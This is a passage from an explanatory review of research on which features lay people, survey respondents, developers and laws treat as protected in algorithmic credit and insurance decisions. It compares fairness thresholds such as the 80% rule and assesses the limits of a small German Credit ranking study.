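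Several participants gave the same number regardless of the metric. P1 set 10% on three metrics, and P7 set 40% on three. They may have been expressing a general attitude, such as "a little unfairness is acceptable", rather than a considered limit for each formula. Luo and colleagues suggest converting all metrics to a common scale from 0 to 1 on which lower is always better, so that a consistency score of 90% becomes a departure of 0.1. This conversion doesn't make ten changed ratings equivalent to a five-point gap between groups. Luo and colleagues point out that it may also not work for custom metrics that have no known maximum.

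## Do larger surveys of the public find the same priorities?

Most large surveys ask whether it is fair for a company to use a feature, but the ranking study asked which features to protect. People can answer the two questions differently. Someone may think it fair for a bank to use income, because income affects whether a borrower can repay, and still want a regulator to check that poor applicants who would repay get loans. Someone else may think it unfair to use telephone registration but not care enough to list it as a feature to protect.

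The survey question is closer to the answers that the ranking study set aside, in which people said which features the model should or shouldn't contain. Luo and colleagues noticed that these people sometimes named the same features as everyone else, such as gender, but were thinking about the model's inputs, not its results.

Survey answers can be compared with the lists from the ranking study when people protect a feature because they think it should not affect the decision. Most of the reasons given in the ranking study were of this kind, so the features that the public considers least fair to use should appear on the most lists. The comparison works for the order of features but not for their urgency, because survey respondents can reject as many features as they like.

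### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports asked a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults which personal data they would be comfortable with AI using in decisions such as loan approvals or insurance pricing. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) gives these results:

| Type of data | Comfortable with AI using it |
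|---|---|
| Employment history | 36% |
| Education history | 25% |
| Location, criminal record or purchase history | 22% each |
| Browser history, medical history or social media activity | 10% each |
| None of the above | 40% |

Relevance explains part of this order, since work history is a better guide to repayment than social media posts are. Medical history came last even though it could help an insurer predict claims, so privacy probably matters too. The list didn't include gender, race or age, so it can't show how people compare these with other data.

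The 40% who chose "none of the above" may have objected to the data or to AI making the decision at all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 45% to 54% of Americans reject any use of AI in decisions such as hiring, loans and parole. Participants in the ranking study, by contrast, started with a working model and judged its fairness.

Consumer Reports also found that 75% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could treat groups unfairly. But when asked to choose up to three priorities for improving financial services, only 22% chose reducing bias in decisions, while 49% chose data security and 44% chose lower costs. Among Black respondents, 32% chose reducing bias. The small studies can't show how fairness ranks against other concerns, because all of their tasks were about fairness.

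A poll from May 2026 concerned outcomes more directly. *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) reports that 75% of US adults want companies to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability, and 73% want to prevent uses of AI that discriminate by income, race or gender. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported both proposals. The poll, conducted for a civil rights organisation, used an opt-in panel of about 1,000 people. Respondents saw fixed lists of attributes and could not add age or remove income, so support for the second proposal might come mostly from concern about race and gender.

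A Dutch survey of 999 adults provides better evidence about individual features (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025, *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*). Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that different ways of setting insurance premiums were fair and logical, and that they let customers influence what they paid. The table shows average ratings for some of the car insurance examples.

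| Basis for the premium | Fair | Logical | Customer has influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, from a tracker | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Price of the car | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Age | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Postcode | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Colour of the car | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Odd or even house number | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

People objected slightly more to the use of house numbers and car colours than to the use of gender, although no discrimination law covers the first two. Their responses on car colour also suggest that whether a factor seems logical matters more to them than whether customers can control it. Respondents thought customers had more influence over car colour than over gender, but did not consider colour fairer to use.

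Perceived logic accounted for 84% of the variation in fairness ratings and perceived influence for 54%. The first figure may be too high. Respondents gave several ratings of each practice in a questionnaire that typically took eight minutes, and some may have treated "fair" and "logical" as the same question.

The Dutch researchers also tested whether learning about an outcome changed people's fairness ratings. They described a life insurer that charges more in poorer neighbourhoods because poorer people die younger, and respondents gave this an average fairness rating of 2.2. When the description added that people with a migration background would pay more on average, the rating fell to 2.0. The effect on a disadvantaged group therefore mattered to people, but most of their objection did not depend on it. The sample was varied but not fully representative of the Netherlands.

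### Lending and car insurance in the United States

An older survey comes closer to the ranking study's subject. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a February 2019 survey that asked a nationally representative sample of 1,095 US adults about a lender and a car insurer. The lender wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time, and would charge those people more interest or refuse them a loan. The insurer wanted to predict who would file a claim. Respondents read that, according to each company's statistical analysis, every type of information helped its predictions. They then rated how fair it was for each company to use 16 types of information, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

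Kiviat gives the average for every item. These are some of them:

| Information about a person | Lender | Car insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Paying rent on time | 4.0 | not asked |
| Credit report or score | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Income | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Number of addresses in the past five years | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Speeding tickets | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Zip code | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Social media activity | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Grocery purchases | 2.0 | 1.7 |
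| Sex or gender | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Websites visited | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.9 | 1.8 |

For lending, the five lowest-scoring items are within about 0.12 points of each other, so respondents considered it almost as unfair for a lender to look at groceries as at race. For car insurance, groceries scored slightly lower than race, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Many ratings depended on the type of company. Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for car insurers to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for lenders. Sixty-eight percent approved of lenders using credit scores, while 36% approved of car insurers doing so. A list of features to protect in lending may therefore be a poor guide to what people want protected in insurance or hiring.

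Views on income show that judging a feature is different from judging its effects. Respondents mostly accepted lenders' use of income, yet most people in the 2026 poll supported a proposal against AI that discriminates by income. People may think a bank can consider whether someone earns enough for a particular loan but should not treat poor people as bad customers in general.

#### The reasons people wrote

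Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their ratings. The most common reason they gave for considering an item fair was that it was related to what the company wanted to predict. Some reasoned from similar behaviour and thought that someone who pays the television bill on time will probably repay a loan. Others reasoned from character and thought that a person who rarely moves house is stable and therefore reliable.

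Some people who considered an item unfair called it irrelevant, but more objected that it lumped together people who deserved different treatment. A count of addresses, for example, doesn't distinguish someone who was evicted from someone who moved for a better job or to be near family. One respondent, writing about insurers tracking which hours people drive, said that a person "might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer". Kiviat concludes that people accept being judged as part of a group if its members seem morally alike, but object when the group mixes people at fault with people who are not.

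Kiviat's respondents were split on lenders' use of past addresses, with 36% calling it fair and 37% unfair. This information is similar to length of residence, a feature in the German Credit data that ten of the 26 participants in the ranking study chose to protect. Some of the ten gave the same reason as Kiviat's respondents, that a person with a short residence may simply have moved. A less common objection in Kiviat's survey was that people should be free to make their own life choices without losing access to important resources. Participants in the ranking study made a similar point about loan purpose.

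#### Why prediction did not settle the matter

Kiviat told respondents that all the information in the scenarios was predictive. A few argued that this made all of it fair to use. Most looked for an explanation of why the information would predict repayment or claims, and often objected if they could not find a good one.

The ranking study left open whether people would stop protecting the telephone feature if they learned that it predicts repayment. Kiviat's results suggest that many would not, unless someone also gave them a convincing reason for the link. However, because every respondent read the claim about prediction, the survey has no comparison group to show how many people the claim persuaded.

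### Do people disagree about facts or about morals?

Two people who disagree about using a feature may have different moral rules, or they may apply the same rule to different beliefs about the feature. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. In 2017, they surveyed 576 people in the United States about COMPAS, a tool that helps judges decide which defendants to release on bail. Of these people, 196 were online crowdworkers and 380 came from a panel that resembled the national population.

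Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of ten features. The paper gives detailed figures for the crowdworkers, 95% of whom approved of using the current charges and 94% of using the defendant's own criminal history. Only 26% approved of using the criminal history of family and friends, and 21% of using education and behaviour at school. More than half called five of the ten features unfair, although none of the ten was a protected feature such as race or gender.

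Respondents also rated each feature on the eight properties described earlier, including whether it was relevant, whether a person could choose to change it, and whether it could cause someone to breach bail. The researchers then trained one logistic regression, the type of model the ranking study used for credit, to predict each respondent's fairness judgements from their property ratings, using the same weights for everyone.

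Using the same weights for everyone, the model was right 88% of the time for the crowdworkers and 87% for the panel. It should often have been wrong if some people cared mainly about relevance and others mainly about choice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people largely share a moral rule but disagree about the features, especially about what causes what.

For comparison, always guessing "fair" would have matched the crowdworkers' judgments about 57% of the time, counting neutral ratings as fair, as the researchers did. Guessing the majority view of each feature would have matched them about 72% of the time. The property ratings therefore add a good deal of information about why individuals differ from the majority.

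Factual and moral judgments are hard to separate in these ratings, though. Someone who calls school grades "irrelevant" to bail might mean that grades don't predict anything, or that a court shouldn't judge an adult by them. People may also have adjusted their ratings of the properties to match a fairness judgment they had already made. The researchers had a separate group rate the properties without being asked about fairness, and its ratings followed much the same distribution. This makes a large overall shift unlikely, but it doesn't rule out that individuals adjusted their answers to be consistent.

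Some disagreements in the think-aloud sessions fit the conclusion. Participants who said that young people can earn a lot made a factual claim about age, which someone might dispute with repayment data. But participants who thought no loan purpose was better than another had a moral disagreement with the person who would favor a business loan over a loan for a television.

The two studies also differ on discrimination. In the ranking study, 14 of the 26 participants said protected groups deserve equality. In the COMPAS survey, the two properties about discrimination did not significantly help to predict fairness judgements. One was whether a feature could harm legally protected groups, and the other was whether membership of such a group could cause the feature. The choice of features may explain the contrast, because the survey did not ask people to judge race, gender or age directly. Respondents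 also disagreed more about these two properties than about any other.

### A bank experiment with real money

Calling a practice unfair in a survey has no consequences for anyone, but a 2020 UK experiment let participants punish practices they considered unfair. The Behavioural Insights Team designed the experiment with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and describes the design in *Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information*.

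Some participants played bankers and chose between two banks. Bank A used ordinary financial information and paid the banker £5. Bank B used advanced computing and a broader range of personal information, and paid £6.50. Another participant, the spectator, could then move real money between a banker who had chosen A and one who had chosen B. Moving 75p from B to A made their pay equal, so the researchers treated any larger transfer as punishment.

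In the neutral version, 17.5% of spectators moved more than 75p to Bank A. Three other versions included a warning that Bank B might end up offering different amounts of credit to men and women, to people of different ethnicities, or to people with more and less social media presence. Across these three versions, 33% moved more than 75p. On average, spectators moved 28p in the neutral version, 63p for gender, 64p for ethnicity and 73p for social media. The differences among the last three averages were not statistically significant.

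These warnings were about unequal results, so they come closer to the ranking study's question than ratings of whether data are fair to use do. People also objected to a gap on an unprotected feature about as much as to gaps by gender or ethnicity. But every version except the neutral one contained a warning, and none of the warnings was about something trivial, so the experiment can't separate concern about these particular groups from a general dislike of a bank with an apparent fault.

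Spectators took far more money, 155p on average, from a bank that avoided UK corporation tax. Women seemed to punish the gender gap more than men did, which would suggest some self-interest, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference.

### Which data people will share for a fairness check

A later UK government survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Demographic Data Study*, examined whether people would supply the data that outcome checks need. Between December 2022 and January 2023, 4,046 adults took part in two conjoint experiments. In the first, they repeatedly chose between two imaginary requests for personal data. The requests varied at random in the type of data, the purpose of the check, who collected the data, whether it identified the person, and who controlled its use.

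People were about as willing to share their sex as their ethnicity, more willing to share their age group, and less willing to share their disability status, sexuality or socio-economic status. They preferred helping an employer check its CV reviews, or a hospital check its diagnostic tool, to helping a car insurer check its prices. They did not significantly prefer helping a bank check its loans to helping the car insurer.

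This order suggests which specifications would be hard to test. An auditor could probably collect ages more easily than disability status, even if people cared equally about both. The order is weak evidence of whom people want to protect. Someone may hesitate to reveal a disability because they fear discrimination, and so have a strong interest in a fairness check.

The second experiment was about organisations guessing people's characteristics from data they already hold instead of asking. Far fewer people were comfortable with this. Of all the combinations, they most disliked a credit reference agency using a photograph of someone's face to predict disability without telling them.

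### Agreement and disagreement with the small studies

Only a few features in the ranking study have a reasonable counterpart in Kiviat's questions about lending:

| Ranking study | Lists (of 26) | Closest survey item | Average fairness of use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | Sex or gender | 1.9 |
| Foreign-worker status | 21 | Race or ethnicity | 1.9 |
| Length of residence | 10 | Number of past addresses | 2.9 |
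| Credit history | about 3 | Credit report or score | 3.8 |

The orders match, as we would expect if people protect the features they think a lender should ignore. Four rough pairs are weak evidence, but the reasons people give support the same conclusion. In both large surveys and small studies, people who aren't shown a list of official attributes judge features mainly by whether they make sense for the decision.

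The results for age match less closely. Age was on 20 of the 26 lists, only one fewer than gender, but the Dutch public considered it much fairer than gender for setting car premiums. This may be because people can easily see why an insurer would connect age with accidents. A representative survey about age in lending would be a better test.

The surveys also give no direct support for the high position of telephone, because none of them included it. They do make the result less surprising, since people rejected groceries and house numbers about as firmly as gender. But people who rate two features equally low may still give one priority over the other, and most participants in the ranking study put gender ahead of telephone. The surveys didn't include dependents or loan purpose either, so it is unknown how many people in the wider public would protect those features.

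## How do these priorities differ from those of developers and regulators?

Researchers who test a fairness method on the German Credit data usually protect gender, age or both, and sometimes foreign-worker status. Lay participants in the ranking study listed about six features each. Luo and colleagues conclude that lay people's concerns extend well beyond those of AI experts and the law. This seems right for developers' published work, but the comparison with the law is less clear because laws differ and most cover characteristics that the dataset doesn't record.

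### What developers protect

According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), all studies of German Credit protect sex, and age can be added by splitting applicants at 25. One exception, *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022), protects age but leaves out gender on the grounds that laws already forbid lenders to use it. So the same legal ban leads some developers to check gender first and others not to check it at all. The second group relies on fairness through unawareness, which can leave a large gap between men and women.

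Convenience also influences the choice of protected features. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) acknowledges that age and foreign-worker status might deserve protection but starts with sex, partly because it is a simple binary and the data contain plenty of men and women, while foreign workers are too small a group.

Even sex takes some work to extract, because the original data combine it with marital status in one variable. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) merges the variable's five categories into two groups, 310 women and 690 men. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) treats the combined variable as protected, along with age and foreign-worker status. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* lists only age and geography as sensitive, and warns that nobody can really recover sex from this variable.

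Developers also tend to use fewer metrics than the lay participants did. Luo and colleagues report that developers often apply the same metric or set of metrics to every feature they check, and that nearly half of the studies on reducing unfairness rely on a single metric. Demographic parity, which no participant chose, is among the most common metrics.

The pattern extends beyond credit. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined how 142 papers used 36 datasets. All the laws and charters they surveyed protect religion, but none of the datasets recorded it. Three datasets had information on disability or health, but no paper used it as a protected attribute. A few papers did protect attributes that the surveyed laws don't mention, such as profession, neighbourhood and alcohol consumption. Developers therefore sometimes look beyond legally protected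 attributes, as the lay participants did, but rarely.

### Why developers choose as they do

Practitioners in hiring typically use legal standards as their default definition of fairness, according to Trindel, who wrote for the hiring-software company pymetrics. But the law doesn't specify which of many groups a team should check first.

Madaio and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, held workshops in which teams of practitioners planned a fairness evaluation of their own product, such as a text predictor, a chatbot or a fraud detector. Each team named many more affected groups than one evaluation could cover. To choose among them, practitioners considered how severe the harm seemed, how easily they could collect data or fix the problem, how bad the publicity might be, and which customers and markets mattered most.

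These considerations can lower the priority of a small or powerless group. One practitioner suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users affected. Suppose a bank has 310 female applicants and 40 foreign workers, and its developers score the harm to each woman as 2 and to each foreign worker as 10. The totals are 620 and 400, so women rank first, although each foreign worker suffers five times as much.

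Prioritising what is easy to fix can also favour people who need little help. One team prioritised British English speakers because it could quickly improve the product's performance for them, though they are hardly a marginalised group. For the fraud-detection team, the companies that ran the money-transfer platforms decided which metric was best. The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag took no part in that discussion. A team member said they "gave in to the commercial point of view".

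Practitioners often lacked the data for the checks they wanted to run. Privacy rules restricted what they could collect, and several teams considered asking their colleagues for demographic information, even though colleagues rarely resemble the people a product serves. Simson and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts the use of data on religion and health, but they don't think such rules fully explain what researchers leave out. For example, researchers could often have treated wealth or property as protected but seldom did, perhaps partly because people tend to see wealth as earned.

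The lay participants had none of these problems. The software already held data on all 20 features, and adding telephone to the list took one click. They did not have to pay for the data, repair the model or justify the results to a customer. Some of the difference between six features and two or three may therefore reflect the effort and expense of checking rather than a disagreement about what is fair.

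The workshops support this explanation. When Madaio and colleagues asked who might be badly served, practitioners mentioned speakers of particular dialects and people who dictate their CVs, as well as the usual demographic groups. One practitioner described the possible factors as almost an infinite list and wanted the company to supply an official list. But these teams mostly worried about how well a product performed for different users, so practitioners who build credit models might have answered differently.

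Official advice to developers is also broader than their published practice. Fairlearn's *How to talk and write about fairness in AI*, a style guide for contributors to an open-source fairness toolkit, advises against focusing only on demographic or legally protected groups, because the most relevant groups may depend on the context. A contributor who followed this advice could well discuss groups such as people without telephones. But the guide covers how contributors write and doesn't show what the toolkit's users check.

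Experts also disagree with each other. *EARN Fairness*, by Luo and colleagues, describes a study of lending by Nakao and others in which data scientists preferred group fairness while loan experts focused mainly on individual fairness, possibly because loan experts deal with applicants one at a time and data scientists see whole datasets. The lay participants most often chose counterfactual fairness, an individual metric, which puts them closer to the loan experts. In interviews about hiring, Müller, Dill and Mihaljević (2025), whom Luo and colleagues cite, found a similar wish to consider individual cases as well as group statistics.

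### What the law lists

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds including race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*). Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Its protection for marriage covers work but not services such as loans.

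The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list of protected characteristics that includes property, language, political opinion and genetic features. It applies mainly to EU bodies and governments, and the directives aimed at private firms are narrower. They prohibit discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in services, but the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to work.

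The table compares these lists with the choices of developers and lay participants. The US and EU columns are based on a 2024 list by Simson and colleagues, which combines US rules on lending and housing. "Loose" marks a feature that only partly matches the legal characteristic.

| Characteristic | US lending and housing law | EU Charter | UK Equality Act | Closest German Credit feature | Developers' choice | Lay lists (of 26) |
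|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gender | Usual | 21 |
| Age | Yes | Yes | Yes | Age | Common | 20 |
| Race, ethnic or national origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foreign-worker status (loose) | Sometimes | 21 |
| Marital status | Yes | No | Yes, but not for loans | Combined with sex in the original data | Rare | Not offered |
| Having children | Yes, for housing | No | Pregnancy and maternity only | Dependents (loose) | Rare | 12 |
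| Property | No | Yes | No | Property | Rare | 5 |
| Receiving public assistance | Yes | No | No | None | None | Not offered |
| Religion, disability, sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | None | Not offered |
| No legal counterpart | – | – | – | Telephone | Rare | 15 |
| No legal counterpart | – | – | – | Loan purpose | Rare | 10 |
| No legal counterpart | – | – | – | Length of residence | Rare | 10 |

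US housing law protects families with children, so treating dependents as a protected feature is less of a departure from the law than it looks. The match is loose because the dataset counts everyone an applicant has to support, which could include an elderly parent. Foreign-worker status is also a rough stand-in for race, since it covers a white Austrian working in Germany but not a Black German.

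Participants never saw marital status, which US credit law explicitly protects, because the ranking study kept only gender from a variable that combined the two. They also could not choose race, religion or disability. Their lists are therefore broader than the law in some respects and narrower in others, but the narrowness is not evidence of what they care about.

The lay participants' priorities on property are closer to the developers' than to the Charter's. Only five of the 26 listed property, although the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights both include it. One would expect this from people who think a lender may consider someone's finances.

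Two newer laws regulate automated decisions directly, though neither sets a maximum gap between groups' outcomes. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It also lets developers, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires automated hiring tools to undergo yearly audits that report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

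US credit law can also make outcomes hard to check. Kumar and colleagues explain that it generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are an exception, because another law requires lenders to report borrowers' race and gender. Lenders may also collect the data to test themselves if applicants can decline to give it, but few lenders do. One suggested reason is that they fear creating evidence against themselves. Most US lenders outside the mortgage market would therefore struggle to meet a lay participant's request to compare women's and men's ratings, even though the law protects women from discrimination.

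### Excluded groups and irrelevant questions

Legislators passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in response to particular abuses. Kumar and colleagues mention testimony in Congress about lenders who required single women to find a man to co-sign a mortgage. A year later, legislators passed the law on mortgage data in response to redlining, in which lenders marked out neighbourhoods where they would not lend because people of colour lived there. Lists of protected characteristics largely reflect which groups lenders, employers or governments have excluded in the past.

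Many participants in the ranking study instead started from whether a feature was relevant to the loan decision. They thought it wrong to refuse someone a loan for not having a telephone, even though people without telephones have no history of oppression as a group.

US law can sometimes reach an irrelevant feature through its effects. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which means explicitly treating people differently on a prohibited ground, from disparate impact, which means a seemingly neutral policy that harms a protected group disproportionately. A disparate-impact case has three steps:

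1. The applicant identifies a policy and shows that it hits a protected group harder.
2. The lender can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant can reply that the lender refused to use a less discriminatory alternative.

Suppose a bank lends only to people with a registered telephone, and all its applicants would repay. If 90 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women have a telephone, the bank refuses four times as many women as men, and a woman it refuses could begin to make a case for disparate impact. If 60 of 100 in each group have a telephone, the bank refuses 80 good borrowers, but women have no disparate impact claim. Someone who included telephone ownership in their list of features to protect would object in both cases.

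This account describes US credit law as it stood in 2022, following Kumar and colleagues. The Supreme Court had not then ruled on whether the act covers disparate impact, although lower courts had accepted since the 1980s that it does. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the act's detailed rules, proposed to state that it does not. Without disparate impact coverage, the act would apply to the telephone policy in either case only if the bank had adopted the policy to exclude women. The law would then differ more from the lay lists.

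Participants and US law also differ on age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects age but allows a statistically sound scoring system to use it, as long as the system doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. The 23-year-old woman who asks for a loan could lawfully lose points for being young. A lender could support this with data from German Credit, where 42% of borrowers aged 25 or under have a bad label, compared with 27% of older ones. Many participants who listed age would not accept this, because they thought age does little to predict whether a particular person can repay.

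*A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* is closer to the law. It counts age as protected but permits different treatment of applicants under 16 and those aged 75 or over. This is a weaker sense of "protected" than that of the participants who called age irrelevant.

### Is a 5% threshold stricter than the 80% rule?

Luo and colleagues report that participants' thresholds were usually stricter than two that developers use, a legal benchmark of 20% and a common standard of about 10%. The legal benchmark is the 80% rule, which comes from US employment cases. It compares two groups' rates of favourable decisions by dividing one by the other. If the favoured group's rate is $p$ and the other group's is $q$, the rule requires

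$$\frac{q}{p} \geq 0.8, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p - q \leq 0.2p$$

The participants' thresholds for group metrics were differences in percentage points, so which one is stricter depends on how many people get approved:

| Favoured group's approval rate | Lowest rate the 80% rule allows the other group | Gap allowed (points) | Ratio if the gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68% | 17 | 0.94 |
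| 50% | 40% | 10 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 | 0.50 |

At an approval rate of 85%, about the rate in the ranking study, a 5-point threshold is much stricter than the 80% rule, which would let the bank refuse 32% of one group and 15% of the other. At an approval rate of 10%, the 5-point threshold is more lenient. It would accept a model that approves one group half as often as the other, which the 80% rule would not.

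A threshold of $t$ points is stricter than the rule only if the favoured group's rate is above $5t$, which is 15% for a 3-point threshold and 50% for a 10-point threshold. A 20-point threshold like P24's is never stricter. The participants' thresholds would therefore not carry over to a selective decision such as hiring, where an employer might accept one applicant in 20. Even a 3-point threshold would then allow rates of 5% for one group and 2% for the other.

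The participants' strict thresholds also applied to different metrics from the 80% rule, which developers use as a version of demographic parity.

The German Credit labels show the effect of this. In the figures that *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* gives, 110 of the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under are good risks (57.9%), as are 590 of the 810 older ones (72.8%). A perfect model would give good ratings to exactly these people. The ratio is

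$$\frac{0.579}{0.728} \approx 0.795$$

so the perfect model narrowly fails the 80% rule. But it passes equal opportunity at any threshold, even 0%, because everyone with good credit gets a good rating. A person who demands equal opportunity to within 1 point has chosen a number that looks 20 times as strict, yet would approve a model that the rule rejects.

The 80% rule does not settle credit cases either. Kumar and colleagues write that comparing two groups' approval rates is usually not enough, because higher courts generally expect the comparison to cover qualified applicants. A lender can still defend a wide gap in approval rates as a business need. No one had successfully challenged traditional credit scores for disparate impact, partly because regulators interpreted business need generously.

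In one respect, the lay participants are closer to US credit law than to the developers. They chose equal opportunity or conditional statistical parity for a total of 38 features. Both metrics compare applicants who are alike in a relevant way, which is closer to what the courts look for than a plain comparison of approval rates.

The 10% standard is easier to compare with participants' thresholds, because it is also a difference between groups. The average thresholds for the most common pairs of feature and metric were lower, between 3.2% and 6%. But several participants set thresholds of 10% or more, and counterfactual fairness doesn't measure a gap between groups. The evidence suggests that most participants wanted smaller departures from their chosen metrics than developers usually allow on theirs.

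### People compared with publications

The ranking study had no expert participants. Luo and colleagues compared what 26 people said in long interviews with what developers do according to earlier publications, which is a different kind of evidence. Someone who writes a paper about a new algorithm may need only one protected feature to show that it works. Choosing gender for that purpose doesn't imply that using other features, such as a person's telephone, is fair.

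A better test would give developers the same list of 20 features, the same software and the same two hours. If they named as many features as the lay participants did, that would suggest published work is narrow mostly because of deadlines, data and habit. If they named only gender and age, the reason might be that training has taught them to equate fairness with the law. The workshops run by Madaio and colleagues make the first result more plausible, but the practitioners in them were planning evaluations of different products and didn't rank a fixed list.

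Nyarko, Goel and Sommers did give lay people and experts the same task in their study of bail algorithms, though it was a narrower one. The public, computer scientists and lawyers shifted their views by similar amounts when they learned that ignoring race and gender could harm defendants.

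## How far can the elicited choices be trusted?

Two paragraphs changed many people's views on bail algorithms, so the choices in the ranking study may also depend on who took part and what the researchers showed them. The most reliable result is the broad pattern that people want to protect features that seem irrelevant to a loan. The exact order of the features is less certain. The metrics and thresholds are the least certain, because they depend most on the screens, the data and the wording of the questions.

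### Who took part

Of the 26 people in the analysis, 18 were in their twenties, 25 had a degree and 15 had never applied for a loan. Luo and colleagues recruited them locally, through a university and social media. The researchers point out that young people in several countries apply for many loans, which is a reasonable answer to concerns about the participants' age but not about their education.

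In an online experiment, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked 80 people whether an algorithm should use various features to predict reoffending or loan repayment (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*). People with more education rated the features as less fair, and so did women compared with men. A group made up mostly of graduates might therefore object to more features than the public would.

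The ranking study's published lists don't show the difference between men and women, with averages of 6.2 features for men and 6.1 for women. Experience with loans doesn't seem to have much effect on whether participants listed telephone either. Of the 11 who had applied for a loan, 6 listed telephone, as did 9 of the 15 who hadn't. Only one participant had no degree, so nobody can check the effect of education.

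Even a random sample of 26 would leave wide margins of error:

| Feature | Lists (of 26) | 95% range for the population, if the sample were random |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 21 | 62% to 91% |
| Telephone | 15 | 39% to 74% |
| Credit history | about 3 | 4% to 29% |

The data clearly separate telephone from credit history, but not from gender. Eight people listed gender without telephone, and two listed telephone without gender. If people were equally likely to favour either feature, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. Gender's lead in first places, 14 to 4, is harder to attribute to chance, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. These percentages understate the uncertainty, because the participants were volunteers.

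The criteria study is not an independent check, because it came from the same research group, also recruited through a university and used the same credit scenario. Both studies described the telephone feature to participants in the same words. The second sample was a little more varied in education, as four of its 18 members had no degree, but five gave computing or IT as their field.

The use of a single scenario also limits how far the choices generalise. In the online experiment, people accepted more features for predicting reoffending than for lending, so they might want to protect fewer features in a court than in a bank. Luo and colleagues say that a different domain, or even a different dataset, could change which features people select, so they emphasise general patterns, such as the breadth of the lists, rather than specific choices. A regulator who wants to know whether the telephone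 feature matters to a particular lender's customers would have to ask those customers.

### What the menu left out

Participants could choose only from the 20 features in the dataset, which does not include race, religion or disability. Some people may have used foreign-worker status to express a concern about race. In the criteria study, Luo and colleagues describe one immigrant's concern as about nationality or race. If race had been on the list, participants might have chosen foreign-worker status less often.

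The menu also makes it easy for a list to look broader than the law. Experts usually protect at most gender, age and foreign-worker status in this dataset. Twenty-two of the 26 participants listed more than three features, so each of them had to include at least one that experts usually leave unprotected. A person who felt that six features was a sensible number had to include at least three.

The four shorter lists are a better test because they could have contained only the usual features, yet three of them include telephone. So people didn't choose telephone just to fill a long list, although they might never have thought of it if it hadn't been on the screen. Researchers could check whether they would have by asking people to list features before showing them any.

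### Cues about protected features

The ranking study's software explained what protected features are and coloured them orange in the causal graphs. The second task had another cue on the counterfactual fairness screen, where protected and sensitive features had their own buttons and the other features were in a drop-down menu. Participants could use this screen before settling on a final order.

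Luo and colleagues reply that the displays in the first task gave context and "were not intended to steer participants". But a display can influence people unintentionally, and the study had no comparison group that saw the features without the colours.

The results give only indirect evidence of the cues' influence. The cues can't easily explain which features people listed, since foreign-worker status was on as many lists as gender and four people put telephone first. The cues might explain some of the order, since gender and age took 16 of the 26 first places and foreign-worker status took two. If the orange marked only gender and age, the two features the researchers class as protected, a cue would likely produce this result. People who already thought of sexism and ageism as typical kinds of discrimination would likely produce it too.

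The criteria study's participants had also heard about legal protection before they wrote their criteria. Six still applied ready-made metrics to features that the law doesn't protect, so they at least didn't limit themselves to the legal list.

### A dataset with the wrong labels

Both studies used the 1994 version of the German Credit data. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported errors in it in *South German Credit Data: Correcting a Widely Used Data Set*. The UCI Machine Learning Repository calls the errors in the original coding information severe. Corrected data were available well before the two studies. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, describes a version with Grömping's corrections.

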